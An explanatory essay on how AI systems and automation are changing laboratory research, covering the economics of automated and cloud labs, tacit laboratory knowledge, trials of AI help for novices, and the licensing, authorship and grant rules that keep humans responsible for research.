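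The record also depended on manual work. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, in which the best mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre. In the automated 384-well plates, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. The robots had narrowed thousands of candidates to a few for people to test in tubes. This is a common and valuable use of automation, but a mixture chosen in one kind of container may not be the best in another. It also may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one of its leading mixtures on twelve others, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts on a standard test.

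Smith and colleagues observe that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, dominate the cost of experiments in such a laboratory. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, describes costs shifting from 95 per cent overhead to 90 per cent reagents. Kelly sells these laboratories, and the percentages will differ between experiments. Ingredients cost the same whoever dispenses them, so they cancel out in *h* − *m*, and automation can reduce their cost only by using smaller volumes. If the ingredients for each run in the earlier example cost another $50, the laboratory would still break even at 267 runs, but each run would cost $55 instead of $70, a saving of only 21 per cent.

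### The long tail

Much research looks nothing like this. In a February 2026 essay, Andrew Carroll recalls that as a new doctoral student he tried to watch a plant cell rebuild its wall. Losing its wall stresses a plant cell, and a stressed cell would have been useless for the experiment. Coconut water contains hormones that help such cells recover, but scientists have not identified all the useful ingredients, and harsh processing destroys the effect. So Carroll cycled to a supermarket, bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water.

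Carroll's doctorate also involved copying genes, putting them into bacteria and producing proteins, all of which machines can now do at scale. But Carroll had other tasks as well, including crossing plants, freezing samples under high pressure and measuring fabric dyes. Carroll calls such work the long tail, meaning a vast number of procedures, each of which scientists need only occasionally. If a machine had taken over the gene copying, Carroll would have spent more time at the microscope.

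A laboratory that changes its protocol every week faces the same difficulty even when every step is easy for a machine. Suppose it runs each version 20 times. Automation saves $15 a run, or $300 a week, so it pays only if the engineer can set up each new version in less than three hours. The first version might take forty hours, but later ones could take much less if the plates and liquids stay the same. A change in the amounts might need only a new list of numbers, as in Ginkgo's campaign. If the scientist replaces the liquid sample with a leaf, hardly any of the old set-up will be useful.

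Carroll predicts that laboratories will automate one task at a time, starting with those where automation is worth most. Most of the long tail of tasks will not be automated until about the time machines can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs. Carroll calls this a prediction about the order of automation, not about what AI systems can do, and expects AI to speed up the process without changing that order.

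The formula gives some reason to doubt that last part. Carroll's long tail mixes rare tasks with physically awkward ones, and the coconut task was both. If set-up became cheap enough, a rare but simple sequence of liquid transfers could be worth automating long before a common but delicate operation like implanting a lens in a mouse's brain. AI could therefore change the order in which tasks are automated, as well as the speed. Carroll's evidence is also mostly one scientist's experience, although many people who work with plants or animals would recognize the description.

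Cheap automation could also reduce long-tail research. Carroll has noticed that companies and funders find it easier to justify projects that produce large collections of data than small, specialised ones. Both kinds of project draw on the same limited budgets. If automation makes the large projects more productive, money may move towards them even though robots can't answer the questions that the small projects address.

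### Laboratories that build their own set-up

In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues try to lower the set-up cost by giving the engineer's job to an AI system that uses GPT-6-Astra. A researcher supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its equipment. The system works out what the laboratory can't yet do and builds the missing parts.

It first makes a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory in which it can plan movements and check for collisions. The simulation is accurate enough for carrying a plate across a room, but not for fitting it into a tight holder. The system practises the fitting on the real robot, using cameras and a force sensor to correct its movements. The model turns each successful procedure into a script, as Claude did in the laser pilot, and the robot calls the model again only if something unexpected happens.

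The main test was an experiment on quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across that glow when light strikes them. The system designed 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, with two wells for each, and wrote a liquid-handling program of 236 commands to fill the plate. A robot arm then took the plate to a sealing machine and on to a plate reader, which heated it and measured its light for eight hours. The most alkaline mixtures glowed most strongly. Ginkgo's staff had done the same kind of set-up work for GPT-5.

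In a harder task, the robot had to load a plate into an instrument designed for human hands, which analyses chemical mixtures. It had to press a drawer to release a spring lock, pull the drawer open and lower the plate into a holder with less than half a millimetre to spare on each side. The system first tried to pull the drawer with magnets, but they came loose before it was fully open. It then switched to hooking one finger of the gripper behind the drawer's front panel. In a separate test, the system designed and printed a missing holder for sample vials, and a robot arm pressed the holder into place.

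People still did a lot of the work. For the quantum dots, they mixed the stock solutions, filled the source plate by hand, described the layout and approved the plan. They had also fitted the magnetic attachment to the drawer and supplied measurements of it. On another platform, an operator had to help work out how far to lower a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it. People also had to step in when the system's agents disagreed and kept repeating the same exchange. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the system couldn't tell whether a step had worked.

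The more ambitious demonstrations, in which several robots shared work across a laboratory or carried samples between floors, were only simulated. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves. *C* still includes the time people spend measuring, approving and correcting, and the time the equipment is tied up while the robot practises. The work therefore shows that an AI system can do many parts of the set-up, but not that it has cut forty hours to one. The saving could grow with use because a laboratory can reuse scripts, such as one for opening a drawer, provided that a person or system checks them again when the equipment moves.

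### Sharing a laboratory

Laboratories can also reach the break-even point by combining their demand. Suppose 20 laboratories each want to run the same protocol 50 times. A laboratory that automated the protocol alone would pay $85 a run, including $80 for set-up, compared with $20 by hand. A cloud laboratory could set up the protocol once and run it 1,000 times, at $9 a run. It can also run expensive instruments overnight, when a single laboratory's would sit idle. Brian Frezza, who co-founded Emerald Cloud Lab, told The Guardian that its most active users do the work of ten scientists in a traditional laboratory.

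95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech launches new cloud lab aimed at speeding up research* (2026) reports that the lab will also spare researchers the weeks of on-site training on specialised equipment that they used to need before they could collect useful data.

Ginkgo's price list shows the set-up cost unusually clearly. According to Ginkgo Cloud Lab, a customer who wants to detect a new molecule with one of its methods pays $799 and waits two to three weeks while the laboratory prepares the measurement. Each sample then costs $44. Including set-up, the average price per sample is about $124 for ten samples and about $45 for a thousand.

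Pooling works only to the extent that customers want the same experiment. A manager at Emerald, quoted in Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*, describes a constant "push and pull" over what each client needs from an experiment. If all 20 laboratories insist on their own version, the cloud laboratory has to pay for 20 set-ups. Sharing also creates queues. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates from GPT-5's experiments stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of the intended 20, which could affect the results.

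Some equipment, such as an optics table, is harder to share than a plate reader. Researchers constantly rebuild optics experiments by moving lenses and mirrors. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that does this for remote users and can restore a saved arrangement. This makes it easier to return to an earlier experiment, but only one user at a time can change the hardware, whereas a laboratory built around plates can work on many projects at once.

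### Why one cloud laboratory closed and another survived

Transcriptic, founded in 2012, aimed to let anyone order experiments through a website. According to Harvard D3's *Ditch Your Pipettes*, customers could write instructions in a formal language or choose from just over ten ready-made protocols. For more complex experiments, customers developed a protocol with Transcriptic's staff, so each unusual order required new set-up work.

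In 2019 Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, an automated microscopy company, to form Strateos. The company opened a robotic laboratory with the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2020 and, according to Strateos' *News and Media*, raised $56 million in 2021. In April 2023 Strateos announced that its drug-company customers wanted automated laboratories on their own sites, and that it would reorganise to design and install them. It went out of business that year.

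The break-even formula suggests why such customers are hard to keep. A drug company that runs thousands of similar experiments can recover the set-up cost without sharing equipment, and it keeps control of its samples and schedule. When it leaves, the cloud laboratory loses its steadiest work and keeps the small, varied orders that need the most set-up per run. Ginkgo has encountered the same demand for in-house automation. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo, which used to hire Ginkgo as an outside research partner, is now buying an automated laboratory from it. Ginkgo can profit from both research services and laboratory sales, but Strateos changed direction too late or with too little money to do so.

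Emerald Cloud Lab grew out of its founders' needs at an earlier start-up, Emerald Therapeutics (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Cloud lab solution empowers access of research tech from miles away*, 2021). It gives customers direct access to instruments and leaves the scientific decisions to them. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case* contrasts this with contract research firms, which design experiments for their clients, and says its users are expected to know which instruments they need and why. That shifts some of the set-up work to the customer. New customers also have to contact the company before they can start, so it can turn away unsuitable work. These differences probably helped, but they don't fully explain the outcome, because Transcriptic also let customers write their own protocols. Emerald is still operating, now in Austin, but it has stayed fairly small, with about 170 employees.

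Cloud laboratories therefore have a working example but are not yet a proven business. Index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Ginkgo expected to use $125 million to $150 million of cash across the whole company in 2026. On the same call, Kelly said that scientists rather than automation engineers had submitted more than 30 of the distinct protocols its laboratory had supported. This is more encouraging than the number of instruments, because it suggests that set-up no longer always needs a specialist. The US National Science Foundation has given Boston University $20 million towards a national network, and such public money may help keep shared laboratories open while demand grows.

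Some scientists will hesitate to use cloud labs even at an acceptable price. In The Biologist's *What are Cloud Labs?*, several say they would miss the chance to improvise or would find it hard to trust data from a distant warehouse. An AI researcher loses less by working remotely and can order enough experiments to make automation pay. Ginkgo already publishes instructions for AI agents to look up its services and place orders. But an agent can order only the services on offer, and an experiment may need a step that none of them includes, such as cracking a coconut.

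## Laboratory skill that is not written down

A cloud laboratory can run only what its customers specify, and written protocols usually leave out part of what makes an experiment work. Some of what they leave out is tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people have not written down and often cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. He argued in a 1958 book that scientists rely on such knowledge whenever they handle an instrument or weigh evidence, and later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

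One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side they are falling to, and moving along the curve brings the bicycle upright again. If *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle of lean and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the curve that balances the lean has radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

To stay balanced, a cyclist who is leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres per second must steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. Few cyclists know the rule behind these figures, and knowing it wouldn't help them, because nobody can do the calculation in the time it takes to fall. A computer can, so a machine may be able to use rules that people can't.

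### Copying a laser

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is the sociologist Harry Collins's work on the TEA laser, in which an electric discharge runs across a tube of gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory developed the laser and disclosed the design in 1970. Collins then interviewed physicists at British laboratories who were trying to build their own. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone with a working laser had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had not built one was never enough, and even long contact with a successful builder was sometimes not enough.

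One obstacle to building these lasers was the length of a wire. A circuit diagram shows that a wire connects an electrode to the capacitor that stores the charge, but not how long the wire should be. A longer wire slows the discharge, and at atmospheric pressure a slow discharge tends to collapse into a spark. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser kept the wire short, sometimes without realising that its length mattered. Others put the heavy capacitor wherever it was convenient, which left the wire too long, and their lasers failed. Once physicists understood the problem, they could write the rule down in a sentence.

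Collins studied only a few laboratories, and some of the builders kept details from their competitors, so secrecy explains part of the difficulty. But laboratories that cooperate openly can have similar trouble. Stanford University (2026) describes four laboratories that tested the same rhodium-based catalyst under an agreed protocol to produce data for a computer to learn from. They measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. Differences in equipment may have contributed as much as differences in skill. An AI system that pooled the four sets of data could mistake a difference between laboratories for a property of the catalyst.

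### What an AI researcher could learn, and how

Collins later divided tacit knowledge by why it stays unwritten. Some consists of facts that people could record but haven't, some is bodily skill, and some belongs to a community and is learned by taking part.

Facts go unrecorded because they seem obvious, because writing them down takes time, or because nobody has noticed that they matter. An AI system can learn these facts once someone supplies them as text. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes "agent skills", usually simple text files in which scientists tell an AI agent how to do a task, and suggests that laboratories could also give agents access to their old notebooks. The Model Hardware Standard lets an agent gather such facts by interviewing users about their equipment. But an interview only brings out what someone thinks to ask or mention, and a laser builder who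 had never thought about the wire would not have mentioned it.

An AI researcher could also look for unrecorded details by trial and error. If a protocol omits ten details and each has two possible settings, there are 1,024 combinations. Changing one detail at a time takes only 11 runs, including one with the original settings, but misses any fault that takes two changes together to fix. Testing every combination is feasible when each test is a drop of liquid in a plate, but not when each is a day of surgery on a trained animal.

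Text is of little use for conveying bodily skill. Video shows how a hand moves, but recording its grip requires touch sensors. A robot can also learn by practising. The LabApprentice model learned when to stop pouring water, which a person would learn by feel, and saved this as a rule. Another robot with the same type of arm could use the rule immediately, whereas each new technician has to practise. The rule might not work for a different arm or a thicker liquid.

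A research community's knowledge includes what counts as clean enough, which published results to distrust and when a strange reading should be checked. Newcomers learn this by working beside experienced colleagues, which is one purpose of a doctorate. Collins considers this the hardest kind of knowledge for machines to acquire because it changes as the community changes, and machines don't take part in the community.

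Language models challenge this view, since they have learned from text alone a great deal about how scientists talk. Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a specialty fluently without being able to practise it. Collins acquired it in gravitational-wave physics by spending years among physicists, and specialists who compared his written answers with a physicist's could not reliably tell them apart. Language models have something similar in many fields, but they don't get local knowledge from published text, such as which incubator in a particular laboratory runs warm.

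One example suggests that a model can also acquire some of the judgement about what is worth testing without working at a bench, which scientists might not expect. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, reviewed the literature and drew on decades of experience to choose two existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind, neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to rank a scientist against a model, and Google DeepMind makes Co-Scientist.

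| Kind of tacit knowledge | From text | From video | From sensors | From its own trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts | Yes, once someone writes them down | Often, if the detail is visible | Yes, for conditions such as temperature or a leak | Yes, if runs are cheap |
| Bodily skill | Very little | The visible part | Force and touch, with suitable sensors | Yes, if mistakes are cheap |
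| A community's shared knowledge | Much of the general part | Some local habits | Very little | Only if people correct it |

### Interviews with twelve scientists

Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on researchers for *Beyond the Desk* to find out why scientists rarely use AI for physical work. The participants had between 2 and 28 years of experience in fields including neuroscience, nuclear fusion, biochemistry, primate behaviour and field robotics. The interviews took place in their workplaces where possible and usually lasted at least 45 minutes. Each participant described their normal work, explained where they used AI and what stopped them from using it more, and sketched an ideal assistant. The team grouped the answers into themes and found three barriers to using AI.

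Participants most often mentioned the damage a mistake could do as a barrier. One neuroscientist spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices to implant in their brains. The surgery takes 8 to 16 hours, and an error can kill the animal. If advice from an AI system saves an hour per use and a fatal error wastes 1,500 hours of work, the advice saves time on average only when it leads to fewer than one additional fatal error in 1,500 uses. Scientists have no easy way to check that a chatbot is that reliable. Mistakes are also serious in fusion research, where a team may get only ten chances to take a measurement on a shared laser.

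The working environment is another barrier. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to avoid contamination. A neuroscientist can't bring a phone into the experiment room because its wireless signals may disturb the electrodes. A researcher who studies chimpanzees works in gloves, in sand and dirt, and finds a clipboard more reliable. These conditions make it hard to use a chatbot on a phone, but a laboratory with approved, built-in cameras and microphones would avoid many of the problems.

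The remaining barrier is tacit knowledge. Fusion researchers handle delicate fuel capsules with precision tools, and Hou and colleagues note that some capsules "feel" right or wrong in a way that neither text nor video can record. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and finds that image-recognition software still does this poorly. A scientist who works with organoids, tiny tissues grown from cells, said that when a pipette falls on the floor, the user puts down what they are holding, replaces the pipette and considers whether to change gloves. People do this without a plan. The scientist's company considered automating the placement of organoids under a microscope but decided that a person was more efficient and reliable.

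Some other examples are weaker evidence for a lasting human advantage. A robotics researcher could not get useful advice from ChatGPT because the robot's movement was hard to put into words, but a video might have solved that problem. A biochemist complained that AI can't plan a whole experiment because it has no information about how the rooms and workstations are arranged. That layout is unrecorded, but someone could draw a map of it.

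Human laboratories also lose tacit knowledge. Ten of the 12 participants described difficulty remembering or passing on what they had learned. Some laboratories had shelves of binders that often went unread, and one scientist said there was "a lot of tribal knowledge". Several participants wanted an AI system that would watch them work, take notes and warn people about mistakes others had already made. Laboratories that adopt such systems will be recording knowledge that AI systems now lack.

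The interviews can't show how common these barriers are, because there were only twelve participants, most of them early in their careers and all working in the United States or western Europe. Hou and colleagues think the participants were probably more open to AI than scientists in general. The team also could not watch the most delicate work as it happened. The study is a good guide to why these scientists don't trust AI at the bench, but they were mostly thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the study didn't test whether an AI system with cameras, sensors and a robot arm could do their work.

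### A recipe and a leaking furnace

Google has tested this more directly. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated furnace for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and leave a thin crystal on a surface. Recipes for this process are hard to copy. Small differences in furnace size, gas flow or the position of the ingredients can change the crystal, and researchers may spend weeks or months adjusting the settings, according to *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin).

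Schmidgall and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of very thin, layered materials. The usual methods involve dangerous etching chemicals or a toxic compound that reacts with air. Co-Scientist generated 272 proposals, and the researchers chose from the highest-ranked ones and refined them. After 25 rounds of experiments, they had a layered crystal that closely resembled the intended material, but they have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

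When the researchers tried to repeat the result, the recipe worked only 11.5 per cent of the time. They eventually traced the main problem to oxygen leaking into the furnace through poor seals. According to 机器之心, the success rate rose to 68 per cent after they cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the seals and improved the maintenance routine. They made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much the seals alone contributed.

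A fault like this can make a good recipe look bad. If each attempt independently has an 11.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.885⁵, or 54 per cent. At a success rate of 68 per cent, it is only 0.3 per cent. An AI researcher that gave up on a recipe after five failures would therefore have discarded this one more often than not, and might have concluded that its chemistry was wrong.

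It was already public knowledge that oxygen can ruin such an experiment. ASME's *Minute Contamination Can Wreck Graphene Production* reports that researchers at Columbia University found that even a small amount of oxygen interferes with growing graphene (a single layer of carbon atoms) by the same process. But no publication could describe the state of the seals on Google's furnace that month. An oxygen sensor or a routine leak test could have revealed this, so laboratories can close the gap with equipment, provided someone realises what to measure.

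The same paper has evidence that AI systems can acquire knowledge that used to take long practice. The researchers described their furnace and available chemicals to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra time on reasoning. Within minutes it produced recipes for three semiconductors: molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide. Each grew as a single layer of crystal on the first attempt, though the team had never grown the last two in that furnace. 机器之心 reports that at least five repeat experiments confirmed the results.

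Researchers normally learn to adapt a recipe to an unfamiliar furnace by trial and error, but here a written description of the equipment was enough. The result is limited because scientists have studied these three semiconductors for years and published many recipes for them, which gave the model far more to draw on than it had for the new route to the MXene. The sample is also small, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true first-attempt success rate as low as 37 per cent.

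Co-Scientist also did fairly well at a task that biologists often do by eye. Given pictures of engineered bacterial colonies grown at several concentrations of a chemical, it predicted how colonies would look at concentrations in between. The predictions matched unpublished laboratory results on three of four measures of shape, but the predicted colonies were too round. Filling gaps between known examples is easier than recognising something new, but it could still let a laboratory grow far fewer routine plates.

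### Foam in the samples

Protein solutions foam easily, and a pipette that draws up bubbles delivers too little liquid. When this happened at Genentech, Claude needed guidance from the company's researchers to see that the resulting errors came from foam, not software bugs. Anthropic attributes such failures to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images, and says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

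Claude had probably read that proteins tend to foam, since this is textbook knowledge, but it had difficulty connecting this to the errors on this machine. Programmers who see an error usually look for a fault in the code, while a technician is more likely to look into the well first. Much of the text about errors that language models learn from is about code.

A camera aimed at the samples, or an instruction to rule out physical causes before changing the software, might have prevented the mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude pursued the wrong explanation or whether it would have found the right one by itself. One episode also can't show how often such mistakes happen. The agent at Carnegie Mellon corrected a concentration that was too high without help, but that fault was visible in the readings, where foam shows up only indirectly.

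### AI instructions, human hands

An AI system that can't do lab work itself can avoid many of these difficulties by directing people, as Robin did in the eye-disease project. The workers supply the manual skill, and they may notice problems the AI system didn't ask about, such as foam or a worn seal. The number of workers and the hours they can work still limit how many experiments can be run, but this limit would loosen considerably if AI guidance allowed people with little training to do the work of skilled technicians.

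The largest test of whether it can is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran to inform policy on biological risks, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. They assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

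AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI seemed to help with some parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to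 2.6.

So few people finished the core set that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of that time, but a smaller benefit that is still useful remains possible.

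AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. This study and the laboratory trial used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only approximate. One likely reason for the difference is that a person at the bench also has to carry out the correct answer by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that watching someone do a task conveys skill that text leaves out.

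Another reason may be that novices didn't know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. Models often recommended unsuitable materials for one of the tasks, and people with little background could not easily tell. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging novices to ask more questions might not help.

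The internet group's results also cast some doubt on the importance of personal teaching. More than half of the group managed to grow cells within eight weeks without AI or a teacher. Experts had expected this to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. Some laboratory skill that is considered tacit may therefore need only a video, materials and repeated attempts.

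The trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available in the last two weeks. Current models are much stronger, especially at interpreting images, and the trial can't show how much they would help. The trial also tested novices, who are harder to help than trained technicians. An AI system doing research could hire technicians, who already have the physical skill and can recognise a bad instruction, and Robin's results show that this works.

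### Guidance while the work is under way

In the trial, participants had to notice a problem, stop working and describe it to a chatbot. LabOS, a system that researchers at Stanford and Princeton introduced in 2025, is designed to guide people as they work. The worker wears smart glasses with a camera, and an AI model compares the video with the protocol, displays the next step and warns them if they seem to have made a mistake. The worker doesn't need to know what to ask or to take off their gloves to type. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, a similar system that uses mixed-reality goggles, which overlay digital information on the wearer's view.

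Live guidance should help most with mistakes that a camera can detect, such as a skipped step or the wrong bottle. A camera can't directly detect that a plunger has reached its second stop or that a capsule feels wrong, so the worker still has to learn to judge these by touch or tell the assistant what they feel. Workers also have to tolerate the warnings. Most of the scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed preferred an assistant that stayed in the background, and one did not want to hear a new instruction every 30 seconds, but several wanted it to interrupt when a serious mistake was imminent.

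These systems could also eventually reduce the need for people to do experiments by hand. Each guided session can produce a video of a person doing an experiment, along with the protocol and the result. Developers could train robot policies on these recordings, which would include the mistakes and recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack. The worker would need sensors in their gloves or tools to also record how a fuel capsule feels.

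## Institutions that train, keep and vouch for experts

An AI system that directs technicians depends on someone having trained them. That training is one job of the expert ecosystem, which is made up of universities, laboratories, careers, licences and professional networks. The ecosystem also keeps people in research long enough to use their training, gives them access to facilities and money, and vouches for their work to others who can't easily check it. An AI researcher can read much of what a university teaches, but under current rules it can't hold a British licence to operate on animals, lead a British drug trial or be an author in journals that follow the main medical editors' guidelines.

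### From doctoral student to laboratory head

Hannah, a hypothetical student, starts a doctorate in England on how mice form memories. She learns to implant electrodes in the mice's brains as an apprentice, first watching an experienced colleague operate, then operating while the colleague watches, and finally working alone.

British law follows much the same order. Under the Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA)*, Hannah needs a personal licence before she can operate. To get one, she must be at least 18 and complete training modules for each category of procedure. Surgery under general anaesthesia and minor procedures on awake animals are in different categories. She then has to work under supervision until the project's leader and the institution's training officer are satisfied that she is competent in each technique and species.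 The Home Office aims to process applications within 20 working days, so learning the surgery is likely to take her much longer than getting the licence.

After her doctorate, Hannah takes a temporary research post in another laboratory. She now has rare skills, and the research system needs to keep her. The prospect of running her own laboratory gives her a reason to stay, but contracts are short and permanent posts are few. If she leaves for a job in finance, her colleagues lose a surgeon and everything she knew about the operation but never wrote down.

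A university gives an early-career researcher access to an animal house, microscopes and technicians that she could not pay for herself. She also needs a grant to start her own line of research. The grant reviewers may never have met her, so they rely on the judgement of the examiners who passed her thesis, the referees who wrote letters for her, and the colleagues who co-authored her papers.

When Hannah wins the grant and becomes head of a lab, she starts doing these jobs for others. She trains students, finds the money to pay them, holds the licence for the project and helps decide when each student can operate unsupervised.

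### The argument that this favours people

At every stage of Hannah's career, other people dealt with her as a person. She could learn some of her skills only directly from other scientists, as did the laser builders Harry Collins studied. Apprenticeship is also an exchange. Experienced scientists put up with a beginner because she feeds the mice, runs routine samples and soon becomes useful. An AI system without hands can't help in this way, so people at the bench have fewer occasions to correct it.

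Her permissions are in her name, so she can't lend her licence to a colleague. The authorities can revoke it if she breaks its conditions.

Colleagues also trust scientists partly because scientists have something to lose. Suppose that faking a result would bring Hannah a gain worth *G*, that others would detect the fraud with probability *q*, and that detection would cost her a career worth *V*. Faking doesn't pay if

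*qV* > *G*

If an expert would gain £50,000 (*G*) from fraud and lose a career worth £1 million (*V*) if caught, to use invented figures, fraud loses money on average when the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. A language model has no career, so this deterrent works only if a person or company stands to lose something when the model is wrong.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Some scientists fake data despite the threat of punishment, and many errors are honest mistakes, which the threat does little to prevent. Checking prevents more errors, and here an AI system has an advantage because its developers can test it on thousands of problems with known answers, which no university does with a job candidate. King still considers human scientists ahead in some abilities, including moral responsibility, social intelligence and recognising which questions are important and not merely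 tractable.

### Licences and trials

In England, Scotland and Wales, research on living animals requires a licence for the place, one for the programme of work, and one for each person who carries out procedures, according to the Home Office's *Research and testing using animals*. An AI system may still choose the experiment and analyse the results, provided that licensed people carry out the procedures. The rule therefore limits how many people are available to do the physical work.

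A surgical robot would be a harder case, because someone would have to decide which person counted as carrying out the procedure. That would presumably be the robot's supervisor, who would then need to be competent at an operation they no longer performed themselves.

Research on people has stricter rules. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in 2024), an international statement of ethical principles for medical research, allows only people with suitable education, training and qualifications to conduct such research. An ethics committee that includes at least one member of the general public must approve the plan before the research begins. A physician or another qualified individual must seek each participant's consent.

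British drug trials also need a chief investigator, who is responsible for the trial's overall conduct. The Health Research Authority's *Roles and responsibilities*, updated in April 2026, limits this role to health care professionals, including doctors, pharmacists, midwives, osteopaths and chiropractors. Many of them would answer questions about a given drug less accurately than a good language model, but they all belong to professions whose regulators can investigate them and stop them practising. If ripasudil, the glaucoma drug that Robin proposed for macular degeneration, reached a British trial, an AI system could draft the plan, but one of these professionals would have to lead the trial.

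Under British rules, the same trial would need a sponsor, which takes overall responsibility for setting up, running and reporting it. The sponsor can be a company, and a commercial sponsor normally has to provide proof of insurance. A company that operates an AI researcher could take responsibility for the AI's work in the same way, but it would still have to find a chief investigator.

### Authorship and grants

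Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should not list AI tools as authors, because the tools can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors have to disclose how they used AI, and journals may treat concealing it as misconduct.

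*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) extends this to systems that can do research independently. Pennock argues that they don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and that their users must oversee them, disclose what the systems did and answer questions about the results. Pennock also rejects the word "scientist" for such systems, whereas King uses "AI Scientist" for a machine that forms and tests hypotheses. They disagree largely about what the word implies, since King defines a scientist by a set of activities and Pennock by the capacity to answer for them.

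Neither position stops an AI system from doing the research behind a paper. But if a person has to answer for the paper, that person needs time to check it. Someone who has *B* hours a year for checking and needs *H* hours per paper can responsibly sign at most *B*/*H* papers a year. With 800 hours a year and 40 hours per paper, the limit is 20, however many the AI system writes. Better checking tools would lower *H*. In mathematics, programs that verify proofs have already removed most of the checking time, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In other fields, many people will be tempted to sign papers without checking them.

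Grant rules can limit an AI researcher's output more directly. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's biomedical research, found evidence that AI tools had enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH (2025) responded by limiting each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. It also stopped considering an application the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed any section. If the agency discovers such use after awarding a grant, it can end the grant and refer the case to the office that investigates misconduct. Applicants at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that the application is "my own original ideas", according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

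British funders allow more use of AI. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, they accept AI assistance with generating ideas, developing hypotheses and analysing data, but forbid applicants to generate a whole application or section without human involvement. A British scientist could therefore openly build an application on a hypothesis from Co-Scientist, while an American would have to judge whether doing so meant that AI had substantially developed part of the application.

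Since October 2026, UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, has made more use of in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. An AI system may write an excellent application, but a person has to attend these checks and defend it. UKRI also plans to have AI assess past applications and to compare its conclusions with the reviewers' decisions.

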